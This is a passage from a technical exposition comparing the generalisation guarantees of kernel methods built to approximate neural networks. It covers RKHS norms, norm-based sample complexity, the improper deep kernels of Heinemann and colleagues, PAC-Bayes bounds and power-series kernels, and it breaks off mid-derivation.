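# Kernel methods that approximate neural networks: generalisation guarantees compared with random features and the neural tangent kernel

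## Kernels, feature-space norms and what a generalisation guarantee says

A kernel method learns from examples by using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, supplied by the user, and fitting a linear predictor in the feature space that this measure defines. The fitting is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve reliably. A neural network also adjusts its features, which makes it more flexible but means that its training has no general guarantee of success. From 2010 on, researchers tried to give kernel methods some of the strength of networks. They built kernels from the functions that a network can compute, and proved that with enough data the kernel predictor does nearly as well as the best network in the class. The amount of data required depends on the length of the weight vector that the network needs in the kernel's feature space, and it ranges from modest to impractically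 large.

### The network class and the trouble with fitting it

A feedforward network turns an input vector x into an output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry of the result. The first layer computes z₁ = σ(W₁x), the second computes z₂ = σ(W₂z₁), and so on, until a last weight vector combines the entries of the final layer into one number. The entries of z₁, z₂ and the later layers are the hidden units. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is written f(x, w), where w stands for all the weights together. With the number of layers and units fixed, each setting of w gives one function of x, and the network class is the set of these functions for all permitted w.

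Picking a good function from the class takes data. In the usual set-up, pairs of an input x and a label y come independently from an unknown distribution, and a loss function measures the error of each prediction. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution, while its training loss is the average over the n examples in the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes classical theory as the study of how large the sample must be for the predictor with the smallest training loss to have a risk close to the best in the class.

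With networks, an earlier obstacle is finding the predictor with the smallest training loss. A loss is convex in the weights if its value halfway between any two settings is never above the average of its values at the two. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill ends up near the smallest loss. The loss is not convex even for the tiny network f(x) = v·w·x, which has two weights and no activation. If the correct label is always y = x, the settings (v, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the setting halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have many such pairs of settings, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged, while averaging the original weights with the swapped ones usually gives a worse fit. Heinemann, Livni and colleagues make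 the general point in *Improper Deep Kernels* (2016) that, when the loss is convex in the prediction, the training problem is convex if f is linear in w but generally not if f is a network.

Neural network training often works very well in practice, but a theorem about the best network in a class does not by itself cover the network that training finds. For kernel methods, the guarantee applies by construction to the predictor that training finds.

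### Kernels and the norm that comes with them

A predictor that is linear in its weights can still be an arbitrarily nonlinear function of its input. A feature map φ sends each input x to a vector of features, which may be infinitely long. The predictor is ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, the inner product of the features with a weight vector θ. The kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their features.

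Take inputs with two coordinates and the kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′)². Multiplying out the square gives

x₁²x₁′² + x₂²x₂′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′,

which is the inner product of the feature vectors (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) and (x₁′², x₂′², √2·x₁′x₂′). Three features are easy to write down. For the kernel (x·x′)⁵ on inputs with 100 coordinates the same expansion has about 92 million, yet computing the kernel takes one inner product of 100 numbers and a fifth power. The Gaussian kernel exp(−α‖x − x′‖²) corresponds to infinitely many features and costs no more.

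One can also start from K without writing down a feature map. A feature map exists exactly when, for every finite set of inputs, the matrix of their pairwise kernel values is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalue (Bach, 2020, *Learning theory from first principles*). This criterion goes back to Aronszajn in 1950. The map need not be unique. The kernel (x·x′)² also arises from the four features x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂², where the mixed product appears twice. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) singles out one natural choice of feature space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This is a space of functions, and it contains every function that is linear in the kernel's features. The RKHS norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that represents it.

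For example, on the four inputs with coordinates −1 or +1, the function x₁x₂ is +1 when the two coordinates agree and −1 when they differ, and no linear function of x₁ and x₂ gets all four signs right. With the three features above, the weight vector (0, 0, 1/√2) gives this function, and its squared length is 1/2. Other weight vectors give the same function on these inputs, because x₁² and x₂² both equal 1 there and opposite weights on them cancel, but they are all longer. The squared RKHS norm is therefore 1/2. The four-feature version, with weight 1/2 on each copy of x₁x₂, gives the same value, 1/4 + 1/4, because the norm depends on the kernel and not on how its features are written out.

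The norm limits how much a function can vary and how large its values can be. A function of norm B changes by at most B times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) as the input moves from x to x′, and its absolute value at x is at most B·√K(x, x). People therefore call the norm a measure of smoothness or complexity. This measure is always relative to a kernel, since the same function can have a small norm in one feature space and a very large one in another.

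An infinite-dimensional weight vector looks like a poor thing to hand to a computer. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) credits it to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1971. Suppose one wants the function that minimises the training loss plus a penalty that increases with the RKHS norm. By the theorem, the search can stop at functions of the form

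f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x),

a weighted sum of kernels at the n training points. Bach's proof takes a few lines. Split any weight vector θ into a part that lies in the span of the training points' feature vectors and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part contributes nothing to the prediction at any training point, so dropping it leaves the training loss as it was. By Pythagoras, dropping it also shortens θ. A minimiser therefore has no such part.

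The remaining search is over n numbers, and it is convex whenever the loss is convex in the prediction. With the squared loss, the solution is α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K now stands for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training points, I for the identity matrix, y for the vector of labels and λ for the strength of the penalty. To illustrate the theorem, suppose the training set for x₁x₂ has two examples, the input (1, 1) with label +1 and the input (1, −1) with label −1. The kernel between them is 0, and between each and itself it is 4. The shortest function that fits both labels has weights 1/4 and −1/4, so it is (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4 = x₁x₂, which gives the correct value at all four inputs.

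### How many examples are enough

A predictor that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones, and a generalisation guarantee limits how badly. The kind that matters here rests on norms. Consider all functions in the RKHS with norm at most B. Suppose K(x, x) is at most R² for every input, so that no feature vector is longer than R, and suppose the loss changes by at most G when the prediction changes by one unit. (For the absolute error, G is 1.) Bach bounds the expected price of learning from n examples, instead of knowing the whole distribution, by 2GBR/√n. To push this below ε, it is enough to have

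n = (2GBR/ε)²,

or, leaving out the constants, about (BR/ε)² examples. That number is the sample complexity: how many examples suffice for a stated error. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and doubling the norm does too.

The number of features does not appear in the formula because the usual proof relies on Rademacher complexity, and the bound on that complexity depends on the lengths of the vectors, not on how many features they have. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. It measures how well the best function in the class can line up, on average, with labels replaced by coin flips of +1 and −1. A class that can match pure noise can also fit real training data yet predict new data poorly. For linear functions, the best alignment with a weight vector of length B is B times the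 length of the average of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its coin flip. Independent flips mostly cancel, so this average has a typical length of at most R/√n, and the complexity is at most BR/√n. Adding features does not change this bound if B and R stay the same.

Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive this bound as one case of a general result for linear predictors, and note that it extends to infinite-dimensional spaces because the dimension does not appear explicitly. They also give a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It adds a term that grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), so making δ much smaller increases the bound only a little.

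Even when a norm-based bound doesn't mention dimension explicitly, it can depend on dimension through B and R. For x₁x₂ on two coordinates, each −1 or +1, B² is 1/2 and R² is 4, so (BR)² is 2. If the inputs have d such coordinates, the function's squared norm B² under the kernel (x·x′)² is still 1/2, but R² = K(x, x) grows to d², so (BR)² becomes d²/2. This is close to the number of features, d(d + 1)/2, so for a single product of coordinates the norm-based bound is barely better than counting features. Dividing the kernel by d² doesn't help, because it reduces R to 1 but raises B² to d²/2. Only the product BR matters, so comparing norms between kernels is meaningless unless their scale is fixed. For inputs of length at most 1, however, the function (u·x)², with u any vector of length 1, has B = R = 1 in any dimension, and the guarantee needs only about 1/ε² examples.

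The norm can also be very large, so a kernel rich enough to approximate every target gives no useful generalisation guarantee for most of them. Bach considers a target known only to have one square-integrable derivative, learned with kernels whose norm penalises derivatives of order s, where s must exceed half the dimension d. His bound on the norm needed to come within ε of the target grows like (1/ε)^(s − 1), which is exponential in d. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this factor is more than a billion, before the norm is squared.

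A small BR proves that the kernel predictor will do well, but a large BR does not prove that it will do badly. With G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 800 for learning x₁x₂ on two coordinates, although two well-chosen examples were enough. The bound can be very loose on an easy problem because it has to cover every distribution and every kind of noise in the labels.

### Matching a class from outside it

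So far we have compared the kernel predictor only with other functions in its own space. A guarantee about networks must compare it with a class to which it does not belong. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) defines the terms for this comparison. An algorithm learns a class H if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of its output is at most ε above the best risk in H. Agnostic learning does not assume that some member of H predicts perfectly, so the labels may be noisy or may come from something that no member of H resembles. Improper learning allows the output to lie outside H, which is acceptable when the goal is good prediction, since a predictor that matches the best network is as useful as the network.

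Improper learning lets a convex method replace a non-convex one, and the argument has two steps. The first is to show that for every network in the class, the RKHS contains a function with norm at most B whose risk is at most ε/2 higher than the network's. The second is to apply the norm-based guarantee, which ensures that, with enough examples, the kernel predictor's risk is within ε/2 of that of the best function with norm at most B. Together, these bounds put the predictor's risk at most ε above that of the best network in the class. The second step is routine and nearly the same for every kernel. The first is more difficult and yields a value of B.

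Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study the simplest case, a single unit that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth step of steepness L. About L²/ε² examples would be enough to guarantee generalisation for the unit with the smallest training loss, but finding that unit is a non-convex problem. Enlarging the class to a set of kernel predictors makes the problem convex, with a running time polynomial in the number of examples. However, their worst-case bound on the squared norm is exponential in L, and the number of examples needed grows with that bound.

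Discussions of kernels and networks often conflate the number of examples an algorithm needs with its running time. Enlarging the class reduces the computation per example but increases the number of examples needed, n. If n is exponential, even an algorithm that is fast as a function of n is slow. Kernel methods already require a lot of computation on large datasets, because inverting the n-by-n matrix takes time that grows as n³, and with a million examples the matrix has a trillion entries. Improper learning also has computational limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if a certain problem about short vectors in lattices has no polynomial-time solution, no algorithm can learn their single-unit class in time polynomial in L, 1/ε and 1/δ, whatever kind of predictor it outputs.

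Three families of kernel methods could plausibly approximate neural networks. The first uses kernels designed so that functions of bounded norm include or closely approximate a whole network class. The second, random features, draws the hidden weights at random, freezes them and trains only the output weights. Bach notes that with very many hidden units this also amounts to a kernel method. The third, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), uses the gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights as features, and describes the training of very wide networks whose weights hardly move. Zhao cautions that a theorem in that regime can explain convergence at large width without accounting for feature learning, the change in a network's internal features as it trains.

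All three give a linear predictor in a fixed feature space, so the same guarantee applies to each, and we can compare the BR of a given function under each kernel. But upper bounds alone cannot show that a kernel performs worse than a network. To investigate this, researchers have constructed functions that a trained network learns but that fixed features provably cannot learn with comparable resources. They have also calculated the error exactly for particular distributions of high-dimensional inputs, and run kernels and trained networks on the same data.

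## A kernel made by averaging over every weight setting of a finite network

The most literal way to turn a class of networks into a kernel is to use the networks themselves as features. Heinemann and colleagues did this for networks of a fixed, finite size made of threshold units, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Their kernel has an exact formula, so a standard convex method can train a predictor with it. Its guarantee requires a manageable amount of data for a network with 20 weights, but an impractically large amount for one with 1,000.

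### Every network is a feature

One usually fixes the weights w and regards f(x, w) as a function of the input x. Heinemann and colleagues fix x and regard f(x, w) as a function of w. An input then has one feature for every possible weight setting, namely the output of the network with those weights. The kernel is the average product of these outputs,

K(x, x′) = ∫ f(x, w) f(x′, w) dw,

where dw stands for a probability distribution over the weights, uniform on a ball and fixed in advance. Two inputs have a large kernel value if networks with random weights tend to give them similar outputs.

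A predictor that is linear in these features has a weighting function α, which assigns a number to each network, and its output is

g(x) = ∫ f(x, w) α(w) dw.

The coefficients α(w) may be negative and need not add up to 1, so the predictor is a weighted combination of infinitely many networks. It is usually not a network of the original size, so this is improper learning.

Training minimises the hinge loss plus a multiple of ∫ α(w)² dw, the squared length of the weight vector. For a label y of −1 or +1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). It is zero when the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The loss is convex in g(x), and g(x) is linear in α, so training is a convex problem. Its solution needs one coefficient per training example. As Heinemann and colleagues note, this is a support vector machine with an unusual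 kernel. The remaining step is to compute that kernel, which is an integral over all the weights of a network.

### The closed form for threshold units

Start with a single hidden unit whose weight vector points in a random direction, and two inputs x and x′ at an angle θ. The unit is on for x when its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of x. Only the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane of x and x′ affects either input, and the direction of that part is uniform around a circle. The directions that turn the unit on for x fill half of the circle. Those for x′ fill another half, rotated by θ, and the two halves overlap in an arc of π − θ radians out of 2π. The probability that the unit is on for both inputs is therefore

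H(x, x′) = 1/2 − θ/(2π).

This is 1/2 when the inputs point the same way, 1/4 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Their lengths make no difference.

A whole hidden layer has k units with output weights v₁, …, vₖ, so the product f(x, w) f(x′, w) has k² terms, each with a factor vᵢvⱼ. When i and j differ, this factor averages to zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The k terms with i = j remain, and each averages to H times the mean square of an output weight. Heinemann and colleagues take this mean square to be 1/k, the value for an output vector uniform on the surface of the unit ball, so the kernel is exactly H. For the solid ball the mean square is 1/(k + 2), which changes only the kernel's scale. The kernel therefore does not depend on the number of hidden units, except for a constant factor. H is half of the simplest arc-cosine kernel,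 which Cho and Saul had published in 2009, and the new formulas in *Improper Deep Kernels* begin with the second hidden layer.

In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer turns x and x′ each into a string of zeros and ones. A unit in the second layer applies random weights to these strings, so the probability that it is on for both inputs is again 1/2 minus an angle over 2π, but the angle is now between the two strings. The cosine of this angle is t/√(s·s′), where s is the number of first-layer units that are on for x, s′ is the number on for x′, and t is the number on for both. The kernel is the average of this probability over all pairs of strings that the first layer can produce.

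A layer of 40 units can produce 4⁴⁰ such pairs, about 10²⁴, but the sum does not have to go through them one by one. Each unit, independently of the others, is on for both inputs with probability H, off for both with probability H, and on for only one of them with probability 1/2 − H each way. A particular pair of strings therefore has probability

H^(N₁ − s − s′ + 2t) · (1/2 − H)^(s + s′ − 2t),

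where N₁ is the number of units in the layer. All pairs with the same three counts have the same probability and the same angle, and a multinomial coefficient gives their number. For 40 units this leaves 12,341 terms. For each further layer the calculation repeats, with the pattern probabilities averaged over the layer below, and that gives the recursion in the paper.

For perpendicular inputs, H is 1/4 and all four outcomes are equally likely. A layer of 40 typically has s = s′ = 20 and t = 10, so the cosine is 1/2, the angle between the strings is 60 degrees, and the second-layer probability is 1/3. Other counts shift the average only slightly, so a second hidden layer raises the kernel value of two perpendicular inputs from 1/4 to about 1/3.

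The correct formula to implement is in the paper's proof of Theorem 3.1, not in the theorem as printed. The printed theorem raises H, the probability for the last hidden layer, to the power N_M, the number of units in that layer, whereas the proof has a power of 1. The network's output is a weighted sum over the last layer's units, so the kernel is a sum of N_M equal terms, and the factor 1/N_M from the output weights cancels their number. Higher powers belong only in the lower layers, where the formula uses the probability of an entire pattern. For one hidden layer of 40 units, the correct kernel for perpendicular inputs is half its value for identical inputs. The printed formula gives H⁴⁰, which reduces that ratio to about one in a trillion. H⁴⁰ is still a valid kernel, so a program would run without an error, but it belongs to a different network, one that outputs 1 only when all 40 units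 are on.

The printed sums also start at s = 1 and s′ = 1, which leaves out the patterns in which every unit is off. This omission is harmless for a layer of 40 units, where the chance of such a pattern is 2⁻⁴⁰ per input, but the chance rises to 1 in 16 for a layer of four, a width the paper's experiments include.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on the smallest norm a weighting α can have while approximating the best network. A single network w₀ corresponds to an α that is zero everywhere except for an infinitely tall spike at w₀, and this α has infinite norm. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over a region of probability p around w₀, α has height 1/p there, so ∫ α² = p·(1/p)² = 1/p, which grows without limit as the region shrinks to a point.

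Heinemann and colleagues therefore assume that w₀ is the centre of a ball of radius 1/L, inside the unit ball of permitted weights, and that the expected hinge loss of the networks in this small ball averages at most ε₀. (This L is unrelated to the steepness of a unit, which L denoted earlier.) With N weights, the small ball fills a fraction L^(−N) of the unit ball, so spreading α evenly over the small ball gives a squared norm of L^N.

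The predictor built from this α outputs the average of the outputs of all networks in the ball. Bounding its risk again uses the convexity of the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses, so this predictor's risk is at most ε₀. The argument fails for the plain error rate, which is not convex. For example, suppose the correct label is +1 and three networks output 0.1, 0.1 and −1. Two of the three have the right sign, but their average is negative.

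The rest is the norm-based guarantee for linear predictors. With the penalty strength set to suit the norm, the kernel predictor has a risk of at most ε₀ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of examples is of order

L^N · log(1/δ)/ε².

The comparison is with ε₀, the average over the ball, so "as good as the best network" here means as good as the best stable network, one whose neighbours also predict well.

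Suppose good weights fill a ball of half the maximum radius, so that L = 2. A network with 20 weights then has a squared norm of 2²⁰, about a million, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives roughly 100 million examples, ignoring constants. That is a lot for 20 weights, but one could conceivably collect them. With 1,000 weights the squared norm is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹, so the formula gives far more examples than any dataset could contain.

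A larger ball reduces the squared norm needed, which for L = 1.01 is only about 21,000 even with 1,000 weights. But a ball this large is not useful, because it fits inside the unit ball only if its centre is less than 0.01 from the origin. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the output weights at the centre are then so small that the averaged prediction is below 0.1 in size. The hinge loss is therefore above 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every input.

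### Margins, and a better bound for one hidden layer

The stable ball is an assumption about the weights, so nobody can check it without finding them. For a network with one hidden layer of k units and d-dimensional inputs, Heinemann and colleagues derive most of this assumption from a margin assumption about the data. Suppose that |wᵢ·x|/‖x‖ exceeds γ for every hidden unit and every input, so that no input lies near the boundary where a unit switches. Moving a unit's weight vector by less than γ then cannot switch the unit for any input. If the output weights can also move by γ without pushing the average loss above ε₀, the stable-ball assumption holds with L = 1/γ. The network has dk + k weights, so the sample size grows as (1/γ)^(dk + k).

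For inputs with very many coordinates, a random projection reduces the dimension from d to order (1/γ²)·log(k/δ) while keeping the margins within a constant factor. The exponent is then of order (k/γ²)·log(k/δ), which does not depend on d. For ten hidden units, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it is still close to 7,000, ignoring constants.

These bounds are much too pessimistic for one hidden layer, because the kernel is then H at every width. The RKHS norm depends only on the kernel, so one can build the imitation unit by unit. If a unit's d weights can move by 1/L, its smoothed version has a squared norm of at most L^d in the space of H. Adding k such units, with an output vector of length at most 1, gives a squared norm of at most k·L^d. A network with 9 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,000 weights, and for L = 2 this reduces the bound from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 51,200. The margin bound falls from (1/γ)^(dk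 + k) to k·(1/γ)^d. Both bounds now grow linearly with width but still exponentially with the number of inputs. For a small image of 784 pixels, the factor of 2⁷⁸⁴ makes the norm bound as useless as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With more hidden layers, the same argument removes only the last layer's width from the exponent.

### The same ball at a logarithmic price

Another branch of learning theory puts a far lower price on the ball. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") concerns a predictor picked at random from a distribution ρ over weights. One fixes a reference distribution π, the prior, before seeing the data, and may then choose ρ in any way that the data suggest. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives McAllester's version for the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk under ρ exceeds the average training error under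 ρ by at most

√[(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2)·log n + 8)/(2n − 1)],

for all ρ at once. KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under ρ of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities.

Let π be uniform on the unit ball and ρ uniform on the ball of good weights. The ratio of their densities is L^N throughout the good ball, so the divergence is N·log L. For 1,000 weights and L = 2, the divergence is 693. With δ = 0.01, about 37,000 examples then reduce the square root to 0.1, whereas the kernel guarantee needed more than 10³⁰⁰ examples.

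Both calculations use the same density, which equals L^N on the ball and zero elsewhere. The kernel's squared norm is the average of the density's square, while the PAC-Bayes bound uses the average of its logarithm. Alquier also presents a bound that uses the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. One plus this divergence is the average squared density, which for the ball is L^N, the same as the kernel's squared norm.

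Heinemann and colleagues attribute the increase in sample size to convexity. That is fair when the comparison is with fitting a single network, but convexity alone does not explain the gap to PAC-Bayes. The average training error plus a multiple of KL(ρ‖π) is also convex in ρ, and its minimiser has a formula, the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density of each network by exp(−λ·training error), for a chosen constant λ, and rescales the result. The Gibbs posterior is hard to compute with because the representer theorem does not cover the KL penalty, so one must sample good networks from a space of N dimensions.

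The simplest sampler is "guess and check", which draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. Suppose the labels come from a teacher network, and let p be the probability that random weights give the same function. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) shows that (log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ))/ε examples then suffice for an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner is in effect choosing among about 1/p candidates drawn before it had any data, and the number of examples needed to choose among a fixed set of candidates grows with the logarithm of the set's size. But guess and check may need about 1/p draws to find a network that fits. If p is L^(−N), it needs L^N draws, while the kernel method needs L^N examples. With 1,000 weights and L = 2, both numbers are 2^1000, which is far too large for either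 method to be practical.

The odds are even worse for trained networks of realistic size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initial weights for Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards, would land in the region around the trained weights where the model behaves almost identically. The estimate is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The estimator tends to give values that are too low, and other regions may contain equally good models, but random search would be feasible only if these corrections raised the probability by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose also interpret the logarithm of the region's volume as a description length, the amount of information needed to specify the network's behaviour. Under that interpretation, the PAC-Bayes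 penalty is proportional to the information in the network, whereas the kernel's penalty is exponential in it.

Good weights can be much more common than a ball would suggest, because a wide network can imitate a narrow teacher by switching off its spare units, whose incoming weights can then take any values. Buzaglo and colleagues count these possibilities for networks whose weights take Q possible values and whose units each have an adjustable scale. They find that log(1/p) is at most log Q times the sum of the number of weights in the teacher and twice the number of units in the wide network. The kernel benefits too, because a squared norm of 1/p suffices for any region of probability p whose networks have a small average loss. But 1/p remains exponential in the size of the teacher.

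Neither theory explains why good weights should be common. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove a converse for Catoni's widely used PAC-Bayes bound. Certifying an error of G from n examples requires a prior that places a mass of roughly exp(−2G²n) on predictors whose training error is about G or less. For 60,000 examples and a certified error of 1.5%, they calculate that the prior must place a mass of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A ball with L = 2 has that much mass only if the network has at most 37 weights. The logarithmic penalty is therefore low only by comparison, and both PAC-Bayes and the kernel theory require the volume of good weights to be assumed or measured.

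### Other activations, shared weights and the size of the sample

The closed form depends on threshold units, because the recursion counts patterns of zeros and ones. Rectified linear units output a continuous range of values, and Heinemann and colleagues left open whether the integral for finite deep networks of such units has a closed form. Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions in an image, so their units are not independent and the pattern probabilities do not factor. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, also changes the integral.

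*Learning Infinite Layer Networks Without the Kernel Trick* (Livni, Carmon and Globerson, 2016) does without the formula. It estimates each kernel value by drawing random weights and averaging the products of the network's outputs on the two inputs. The draws only have to estimate an average, so none of them needs to land among the good weights. The method works for the squared loss and for any network with outputs between −1 and 1, including convolutional ones. It goes through the examples one at a time and keeps one coefficient for each, as an ordinary kernel method would, but uses a sampled estimate wherever it needs the current prediction. If an estimate is implausibly large, the method shrinks all the coefficients to a quarter of their values.

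To come within ε of the best function of norm B, Livni and colleagues need of order B²/ε² examples, the same as with an exact kernel. They also need B⁸/ε⁴ random draws in total, up to logarithmic factors. Their result removes the restriction to threshold units, at least for the squared loss, but B² is still 1/p when the region of good weights has probability p. For the stable ball, B² is L^N with any activation function.

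A sample size polynomial in the number of weights would need some further assumption about the data or the network. Heinemann and colleagues call finding such an assumption the key open problem. They did not expect convexity alone to make learning efficient, because hardness results already rule out efficient improper learning of intersections of half-spaces, which threshold networks with one hidden layer can represent. Those hardness results rest on unproved assumptions about computation.

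## Power-series kernels that contain every network with bounded weights

Limiting the size of the weights can make the required number of examples independent of the number of units. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a kernel to do this for a single unit in 2010, and a 2016 paper extended their construction to networks of any fixed depth. Both kernels use products of input coordinates as features, so any activation function with a suitable power series becomes linear in feature space. The norm of this linear function depends on the coefficients of the series and the size of the weights. It is modest for shallow networks with a quadratic activation, but at least exponential in the weight bound for smooth versions of the usual activations.

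### A single unit as a sum of monomials

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a unit φ(w·x), where the input x and the weight vector w both have length at most 1. Their main example is the sigmoid φ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−4La)), which rises from 0 to 1 and has slope L at its steepest point. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − x·x′/2).

The features of K are the monomials of every degree, meaning all products of input coordinates. Each product of j coordinates is scaled by 2^(−j/2) and appears once for every ordering of its coordinates. Multiplying each feature of x by the same feature of x′ and summing over all products of j coordinates gives 2^(−j)·(x·x′)^j. Summing this geometric series over j gives K.

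Now let p(a) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a² + … be a polynomial or an infinite power series. To write p(w·x) as a linear function of the features, give the feature built from coordinates k₁, …, kⱼ the weight

βⱼ · 2^(j/2) · w_k₁ · … · w_kⱼ.

The powers of 2 cancel, and the terms of degree j add up to βⱼ(w·x)^j, as they should. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of 2^j·βⱼ²·‖w‖^(2j). Since w has length at most 1, the squared RKHS norm of p(w·x) is at most

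β₀² + 2β₁² + 4β₂² + 8β₃² + …

The number of input coordinates does not appear, so the inputs can themselves be feature vectors of another kernel, even infinitely long ones.

For the function (w·x)², the bound is 4. Since K(x, x) can be as large as 2, (BR)² is 8, compared with 1 for the kernel (x·x′)², whose features are all of degree two. The extra factor of 8 comes from not having to know the degree in advance. The activation function doesn't have to be known either, because the guarantee compares the same predictor with every p whose coefficients keep this sum below B².

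### The cost of a sigmoid

The sigmoid has a power series around zero, but the series converges only for |a| below π/(4L), which is about 0.26 when L = 3. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore approximate the sigmoid with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family whose members stay between −1 and 1 on the whole interval from −1 to 1. The weight on the nth member shrinks at least as fast as (1 + π/(4L))^(−n), up to a constant factor, so a degree of order L·log(L/ε) is enough for an error of ε. However, the coefficients of the Chebyshev polynomials themselves grow exponentially with the degree, and the norm formula multiplies their squares by further powers of 2. The result is a squared norm of

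B² = 2L⁴ + exp(7L·log(2L/ε) + 3).

Their Theorem 2 states that, for L of at least 3, the kernel predictor's expected absolute error is within ε of that of the best sigmoid unit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

(8B²/ε²) · (2 + 9√log(8/δ))².

With L = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the squared norm is about 4.4 × 10³⁸ and the number of examples is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁴. A slope of 3 is not very steep, since the output climbs from 5% to 95% as w·x goes from −0.25 to 0.25.

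For comparison, suppose one could find the single unit with the smallest training loss. Their Theorem 1 then requires only

((2L + 3√(2·log(8/δ)))/ε)²

examples, or about 24,200 for the same values. But their method of finding such a unit, which assumes a piecewise-linear step of slope L, tries every set of 4L²/ε² training examples and solves a convex problem for each. Here that means every set of 3,600 examples out of 24,200, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them.

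The requirement of 10⁴⁴ examples is partly due to loose constants, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. An intermediate step of their proof uses a polynomial of degree 16 in this example and gives a squared norm of about 4 × 10²⁸, which reduces the requirement to about 10³⁴ examples. The 1/2 in the kernel is also arbitrary. With the kernel 1/(1 − 0.9·x·x′), the multiplier on a squared coefficient of degree 20 falls from about a million to about 8, while R² rises only from 2 to 10. But neither change removes the exponential growth, because the coefficients of the approximating polynomial grow with its degree whichever kernel is used.

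If w·x stays close to zero on the data, a polynomial of low degree may match the sigmoid well enough, and the norm can be far smaller. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest choosing B by cross-validation instead of using the worst-case formula.

The theorem does not cover threshold units, because their slope is infinite at the jump. One can still compare the predictor with a threshold unit by counting every input close to the boundary as an error. For the piecewise-linear step, "close" means within 1/(2L) of the boundary, so L = 3 corresponds to a margin of 1/6. Halving the margin doubles L, which roughly squares the exponential part of the sample size.

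### Applying the feature map repeatedly

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, extend the construction to deep networks. They halve the kernel, giving 1/(2 − x·x′), so that an input of length at most 1 has a feature vector of length at most 1. That vector can then serve as the input to the same feature map. For k hidden layers one applies the map k times, and the kernels follow the recursion

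K₀ = x·x′, Kₚ = 1/(2 − Kₚ₋₁).

Two perpendicular inputs have K₀ = 0, and then K₁ = 1/2, K₂ = 2/3, K₃ = 3/4 and in general Kₚ = p/(p + 1). An input of length 1 always has similarity 1 with itself. A little algebra shows that each step adds exactly 1 to 1/(1 − K), so for two different inputs of length 1

1/(1 − Kₚ) = p + 1/(1 − x·x′).

Computing a kernel value therefore takes only one inner product and a short formula, even for a deep network. Under this formula, all pairs of inputs become more similar with depth. Even two opposite inputs, with x·x′ = −1, have a similarity of 7/9 after four steps.

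The networks can have any number of units, but their weights must satisfy two bounds. Each unit in the first hidden layer has an incoming weight vector of length at most L. For every later unit, including the output, the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to at most L.

The proof that the RKHS of Kₖ contains all these networks is by induction on the layers. The input to a first-layer unit is w·x, which is linear in x and has norm at most L in the space of K₀. Suppose that the input to every unit in some layer is a function with norm at most λ in the space of Kₚ₋₁. Such a function is an inner product ⟨v, z⟩, where z is the feature vector of x after p − 1 applications of the map and v has length at most λ. If the activation σ has the power series β₀ + β₁a + β₂a² + …, then the unit's output σ(⟨v, z⟩) is linear in the monomials of z, which are the features of Kₚ. Halving a kernel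 doubles the squared norms in its space, so the squared norm of the output is at most the sum of 2^(j+1)·βⱼ²·λ^(2j).

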